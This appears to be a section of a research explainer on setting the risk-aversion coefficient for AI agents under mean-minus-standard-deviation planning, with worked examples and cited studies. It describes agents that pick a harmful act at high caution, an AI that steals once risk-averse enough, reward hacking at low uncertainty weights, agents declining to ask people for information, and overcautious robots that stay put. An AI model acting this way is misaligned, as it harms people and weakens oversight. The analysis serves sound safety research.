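|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | hack |
| 0.25 | 11 | 9.5 | 6.75 | 5 | 0 | hack |
| 0.65 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 6.35 | 5 | 0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | detour |
| 3 | −22 | −7 | 4 | 5 | 0 | harmful act |
| 8 | −82 | −37 | −1 | 5 | 0 | harmful act |

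The agent switches from the hack to the shortcut at α = 0.5, to the detour at 0.8 and to the harmful act at 2. It never switches again, because the harmful act's return has an SD of zero, so raising α doesn't lower its score. Without the harmful act, the agent would keep taking the detour until α reached 7 and do nothing above that.

Suppose the true returns are −10 for the hack, −1 for the shortcut, 7 for the detour and −20 for the harmful act. As α rises, the agent's true return improves from −10 to −1 to 7, then drops to −20, so the most cautious agent does more damage than the risk-neutral one.

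The predicted SD of the chosen plan can't increase as α rises. Suppose the agent chooses plan A at α₁ and plan B at a higher value α₂. Then A scores at least as high as B at α₁, and B scores at least as high as A at α₂. Adding the two inequalities gives (α₂ − α₁)(SD_A − SD_B) ≥ 0, so B's SD can't be higher than A's. B's predicted mean can't be higher either, or the agent would already have preferred B at α₁. No such result holds for the true return, which doesn't appear in the objective J.

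The range of α in which the agent behaves well depends on what else it could do:

| Change to the example | α at which it takes the detour | Choice above that range |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 to 2 | harmful act |
| no harmful act | 0.8 to 7 | nothing |
| harmful act has an SD of 0.5 | 0.8 to 4 | harmful act, then nothing above 10 |
| harmful act has a mean of 6.5 | never | – |
| detour has an SD of 0 | above 0.67 | – |
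| doing nothing returns a certain 5.5 | 0.8 to 1.5 | nothing |

If the harmful act has a mean return of 6.5, it overtakes the shortcut at α = 0.75, before the detour does, so no value of α is safe. A good plan with a guaranteed return keeps the agent from choosing the harmful act at every high α. A fallback with a high return, such as handing the task back to a person, also does this, but it makes the agent abandon the detour at a lower α.

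### Choosing a certain loss

The harmful act scores well because the agent is wrong about it, but a very risk-averse agent can also choose a bad outcome that it predicts correctly. Cacciamani and colleagues found this in a gridworld where the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 35 for reaching the goal, and loses 35 for hitting an obstacle. An episode lasts at most 35 steps, and the agent moves at random in 8 percent of steps. Their agents penalise the squared difference between each reward and the average reward at that time step, rather than the standard deviation of the return.

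The agent took the shortest path to the goal when alpha was small, but headed straight for an obstacle when alpha was very large. Avoiding the obstacles for all 35 steps would also have lost the agent 35 points, and a random move might have made the result even worse.

At intermediate values of α, the agent moved next to the goal and then made two extra moves before entering it. The researchers suggest that this made the timing of the reward more predictable, since a run delayed by random moves can still reach the goal by the sixth step but not by the fourth. A penalty on the SD of the total return would give the agent much less reason to wait, because two steps change the total by only 2 points. But that penalty could still lead the agent into the obstacle. If the path to the goal had a mean return of 25 and an SD of 20, and the only alternative was to hit the obstacle for a certain −35,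 the agent would choose the obstacle once α exceeded 3.

Forethought describes a similar limit for AIs that are risk-averse about money. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal for a 99 percent chance of $10. With the exponential utility that Forethought recommends, it cooperates at a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar but steals once the coefficient exceeds about 0.07. An AI that applied the mean-minus-SD rule to dollars would steal once α exceeded about 0.97.

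### Sweeps of the risk coefficient

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Panagiotis Liampas, 2023) compared mild and strong caution in an agent that was learning its reward from a human. The experiment used 12 × 12 gridworlds in which each cell has several measured features, and the agent doesn't know how much each feature affects the reward. The planner draws reward functions from the agent's posterior and calculates the reward each gives for a cell. It then assigns the cell one of four values: the mean minus the variance, the mean minus 100 times the variance, the lowest of 10 draws, or the lowest of 100 draws.

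Liampas measured the variance of the trajectory's return across the posterior, and regret, the true return the robot loses compared with a planner that knows the true reward. A coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of the two and eliminated regret soonest. In the trajectories Liampas plotted, a coefficient of 100 and planning for the worst case over 100 draws both kept the robot near its start.

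This supports moderate caution over extreme caution, but two coefficients are too few to locate the best value. They also aren't values of α, because the planner penalised the variance of each cell's reward, not the SD of the return. Suppose a route crosses n cells of one unfamiliar terrain, where the reward per cell has an SD of s. With a coefficient of c, the penalties add up to c·n·s², while the SD of the return is n·s. The coefficient therefore acts like α = c·s. A coefficient of 100 corresponds to an α of 100 if s is 1, but only 10 if s is 0.1.

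A more recent sweep, in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026), covers a smaller range. Abdin trained a planner for a spacecraft that chooses which satellites to inspect within 25 days. Risky inspections earn an extra 2.5 points if they succeed, but 15 percent of them fail and lose 8 points. For a satellite worth 2.5 points, the risk raises the expected reward by 0.55. At each decision, the planner subtracts a multiple of the predicted variance of the remaining return. The SDs below are the square roots of the variances Abdin measured over 4,000 test missions.

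| Weight on variance | Mean return | SD | Missions with a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 6.50 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 5.36 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 4.49 | 7.5% |

At the highest weight, the planner lost about a quarter of its mean return and cut the share of failed missions by about 40 percent. It earned less on average than a planner that picked satellites at random, which had a mean return of 7.01 but failed in 13.1 percent of missions. Under the mean-minus-SD rule, the risk-neutral policy scores highest of the three trained policies for α below 0.98, the middle one for α between 0.98 and 1.37, and the most cautious one above that.

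The spacecraft has to keep inspecting as long as it can reach another satellite, so it can't protect itself by doing nothing. That probably explains some of the failures that remained at the highest weight.

Abdin also calculated the frontier of best possible trade-offs between mean and variance. One policy on this frontier, with a variance of 28.3, had a higher mean and slightly lower variance than the middle policy in the table, so the mean-minus-SD rule would prefer it at every α. Yet it failed in 14.2 percent of missions, against 10.0 percent for the middle policy and 12.9 percent for the risk-neutral one. Abdin attributes the difference to how the two methods measure variance. The frontier policies can reduce overall variance by making easy and hard missions give similar returns, while the trained planner mainly avoids risky inspections. An agent can therefore lower the SD of its return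 without lowering its chance of failure.

Other methods also seem to work best in a middle range. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* has the agent divide its estimates by a measure of uncertainty. Hacking returned when the weight on uncertainty was below 2, the agent avoided the traps at 5, and it became too cautious above 10. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with their overlap penalty, as described earlier. *Pessimism's Paradox* studied a different kind of caution, which keeps a language model close to a reference model in its first stage of training. Stricter settings were associated with more reward hacking later, though the paper tested only three settings.

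### Blindness to success

A robot that penalises uncertainty too heavily can ignore its goal and stay in states it considers safe, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Liampas also warns that an even higher penalty can lead an agent to perform a harmful action because its reward is certain and every intended action is uncertain. This happens in the five-plan example.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) had used the term for a failure of training. The paper studies agents that try to maximise the tail average by running a batch of episodes and learning only from the worst few. In its Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The shortest path passes a spot where, one time in five, a guard takes away points, 32 on average. The long path avoids the guard and has the best tail average.

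A standard agent that learned from the worst 5 percent of episodes never found the long path. Early in training, up to 90 percent of its episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, so they all had the same low return. The update multiplies each selected episode by the gap between its return and the 5 percent quantile. In those episodes the gap is zero, and the agent discards all the better ones, so nothing changes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction b of episodes share the lowest return, and the agent learns from the worst fraction e of N episodes per batch, its chance of escaping within n updates is at most

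n · exp(−2N(b − e)²)

when b is larger than e. For b = 0.25, e = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

An agent that follows the gradient of J learns from all its episodes, but it can learn to avoid rare successes. Suppose it returns −32 in 90 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean is −28.8 and its SD is 9.6. With α = 1, the formula in the section on planning gives each failure a credit of −32.5 and each success a credit of −43.2, so the agent learns to succeed even less often. At this success rate, the same happens for any α above 0.75. At α = 1, it stops happening once the agent succeeds in more than about 15 percent of episodes.

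Greenberg and colleagues solve their version by training on all episodes at first, which makes the agent risk-neutral, and gradually narrowing to the worst ones. They also run more episodes under difficult conditions, so the agent still learns about the guard. Their agent learned the long path, and it did better than the standard method on both the tail average and the mean in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task.

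A schedule helps when a better plan exists under the agent's objective but training fails to find it. It doesn't help if staying near the start has the highest score, as may have been true for Liampas's robot. In that case, the designer has to lower the penalty or reduce the robot's uncertainty.

### Learning makes the agent less cautious

As an agent learns about its reward, the SD of its estimated return falls, so the penalty α · SD shrinks even if α stays fixed. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the shortcut's return is normally distributed with an SD of 6, and each answer from a person is an independent estimate of that return with an error SD of 6. After n answers the agent's SD is 6/√(1 + n), so three answers halve it. If those answers average 11, the shortcut's score at α = 1 rises from 5 to 8, and the agent chooses it over the detour. If they average −1, the true return, the agent's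 mean falls from 11 to 2 and the score falls to −1.

Liampas's robot shows the same effect. Each question presents several possible reward functions, and the person picks the one that produces the best behaviour in each of several gridworlds. With five gridworlds per question, the robot had identified the true reward after six questions, or 30 answers. Until then, the cautious planner lost much more return than a risk-neutral planner. Its regret dropped abruptly when the risk-neutral planner became optimal. In another test, Liampas introduced features the robot had never seen. While the robot was very unsure about them, the cautious planner's variance was about half the risk-neutral planner's. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, so people might teach the robot more slowly and less accurately.

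A designer therefore doesn't have to lower α as the agent learns, at least if most of the uncertainty is about the reward. But the penalty for uncertainty about the reward also stops protecting people once the agent is certain, even if it has learned the wrong reward from people's answers.

This also affects which questions the agent asks. An agent that asks about whatever it is most uncertain about will never ask about the harmful act, because it is already confident of the answer. Someone else has to choose some of the questions, and these should include questions about acts that the agent considers certain.

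A high α can make the agent avoid asking for useful information. Suppose it has only the shortcut and the detour, and assigns equal probability to the shortcut returning 17 or 5. It can ask a person which is correct without penalty. If the answer is 17, it takes the shortcut, and otherwise it takes the detour. Asking gives a mean return of 12 and an SD of 5.05, while taking the detour without asking gives a mean of 7 and an SD of 1. Above α = 1.23, the agent prefers not to ask.

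As in the free-ticket problem, the rule penalises the possibility of good news. After a bad answer, the agent does what it would have done anyway, and after a good one, it gets 17 instead of about 7. A designer can avoid this by having the agent score its best plan for each answer separately, then average the scores. At α = 1.5, the scores are 17 after a good answer and 5.5 after a bad one. Their average is 11.25, compared with 5.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

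### Ways to choose alpha

A designer can choose α by deciding what chance of failure is acceptable. As calculated earlier, α = 1.645 gives a 5 percent chance of a return at or below J if returns are normal, and α = 4.36 keeps that chance to at most 5 percent for any distribution. In the five-plan example, the agent takes the detour at 1.645 but commits the harmful act at 4.36. A designer who assumed normal returns but accepted only a 1 percent chance would set α at 2.33 and also get the harmful act. The calculation limits failures only if the agent's predictive distribution is right, and here it is wrong about the act whose return the agent predicts most confidently.

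Abdin proposes choosing the weight from measured failure rates instead. An operator who could accept 10 percent failures would choose a weight of 0.1 and give up 1.12 points of mean return. A normal distribution with the mean and SD at that weight would give a failure rate of 7.2 percent, and any distribution with the same mean and SD would give at most 32 percent. Measuring the failure rate is better than relying on either estimate, as long as the test missions resemble the real ones and the reward counts every kind of failure.

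A designer can also run the agent on held-out tasks and keep the α that earns the most true reward. This requires someone who can recognise the true reward, at least in the tests, and tests that include the dangerous options. On tasks like the example but without the harmful act, every α between 0.8 and 7 leads to the detour. If a designer picked 4 to leave a margin on both sides, the agent would choose the harmful act as soon as it became available. The best α can also differ between similar tasks, as it did for the simulated robots of Clavier and colleagues.

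A schedule like the one Greenberg and colleagues use makes training easier, but the designer still has to choose the final α. It also makes the agent least cautious at the start, when it has learned least, so it suits a simulator but not a robot among people. Outside a simulator, a designer might start with a high α and lower it as the agent learns. But learning already shrinks the penalty, so lowering α as well would relax the agent's caution twice for the same evidence.

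The remaining method is to copy the attitude to risk of the person the agent works for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews ways to measure it. In a well-known test by Holt and Laury, people make ten choices between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each option's higher amount rises from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B. Between 56 and 81 percent of participants, depending on the condition, were risk-averse and stayed with A longer.

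Such answers give a range for α. Someone who follows the mean-minus-SD rule and picks A six times has an α between 0.31 and 0.55. With an α in that range, the agent in the five-plan example would choose the hack or the shortcut.

Measured attitudes to risk are also unreliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that results vary between people, methods and contexts, and that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their actual ones. When Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India real lotteries, some worth more than a month's income, they became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. A single α can't reproduce this change, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the rule's choices unchanged. More importantly, someone's willingness to gamble at known odds doesn't indicate how likely the agent is to have misunderstood its task.

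### Who should set it

Whether users should set α depends partly on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which act in a user's name, from off-the-shelf tools, which people use to get a result. An assistant that arranges someone's meetings is a proxy, and it represents that person badly if it takes risks they never would. This is one reason to let users set α. Another is that people may value their approach to risk for its own sake. A client whose adviser secretly gambled their savings and won might still feel wronged.

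The point of a tool is to get a good result, and developers may know better than users how much caution that takes. People who are cautious about every single investment can end up with much less at retirement. Some attitudes to risk also endanger other people, and a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. Developers also have their own interests at stake. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy.

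Between full control by users and full control by developers, Clatterbuck and colleagues list several compromises. A developer could copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or offer a menu. They give the example of three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab:

| Portfolio | Annual return | SD | α at which the rule selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
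| Aggressive | 10.0% | 20.5% | below 0.12 |
| Moderate | 9.4% | 15.6% | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Conservative | 8.1% | 9.1% | above 0.20 |

The last column applies the mean-minus-SD rule to Schwab's figures. The customer chooses between attitudes to risk without seeing a coefficient, and the broker leaves out extremes such as an all-stock portfolio. A menu like this depends on a long record of results, which a new AI agent doesn't have.

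If nobody knows the user's attitude to risk, one proposal is to use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute this proposal to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends it for decisions made on other people's behalf. In the five-plan example, this default would be unsafe if α values above 2 counted as reasonable. Thoma's argument about designers of many machines, discussed earlier, favours risk neutrality instead.

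Part of this dispute arises because a single alpha is used for both chance and doubt. With the split rule, users could set α_c, the weight on chance, according to how much average return they are willing to give up for a steadier result. The weight on doubt, α_d, has to allow for mistakes in the agent's model and reward. Users can't easily judge how common those mistakes are, and other people may suffer the consequences, so the developer is better placed to set α_d and should at least keep users from lowering it to zero.
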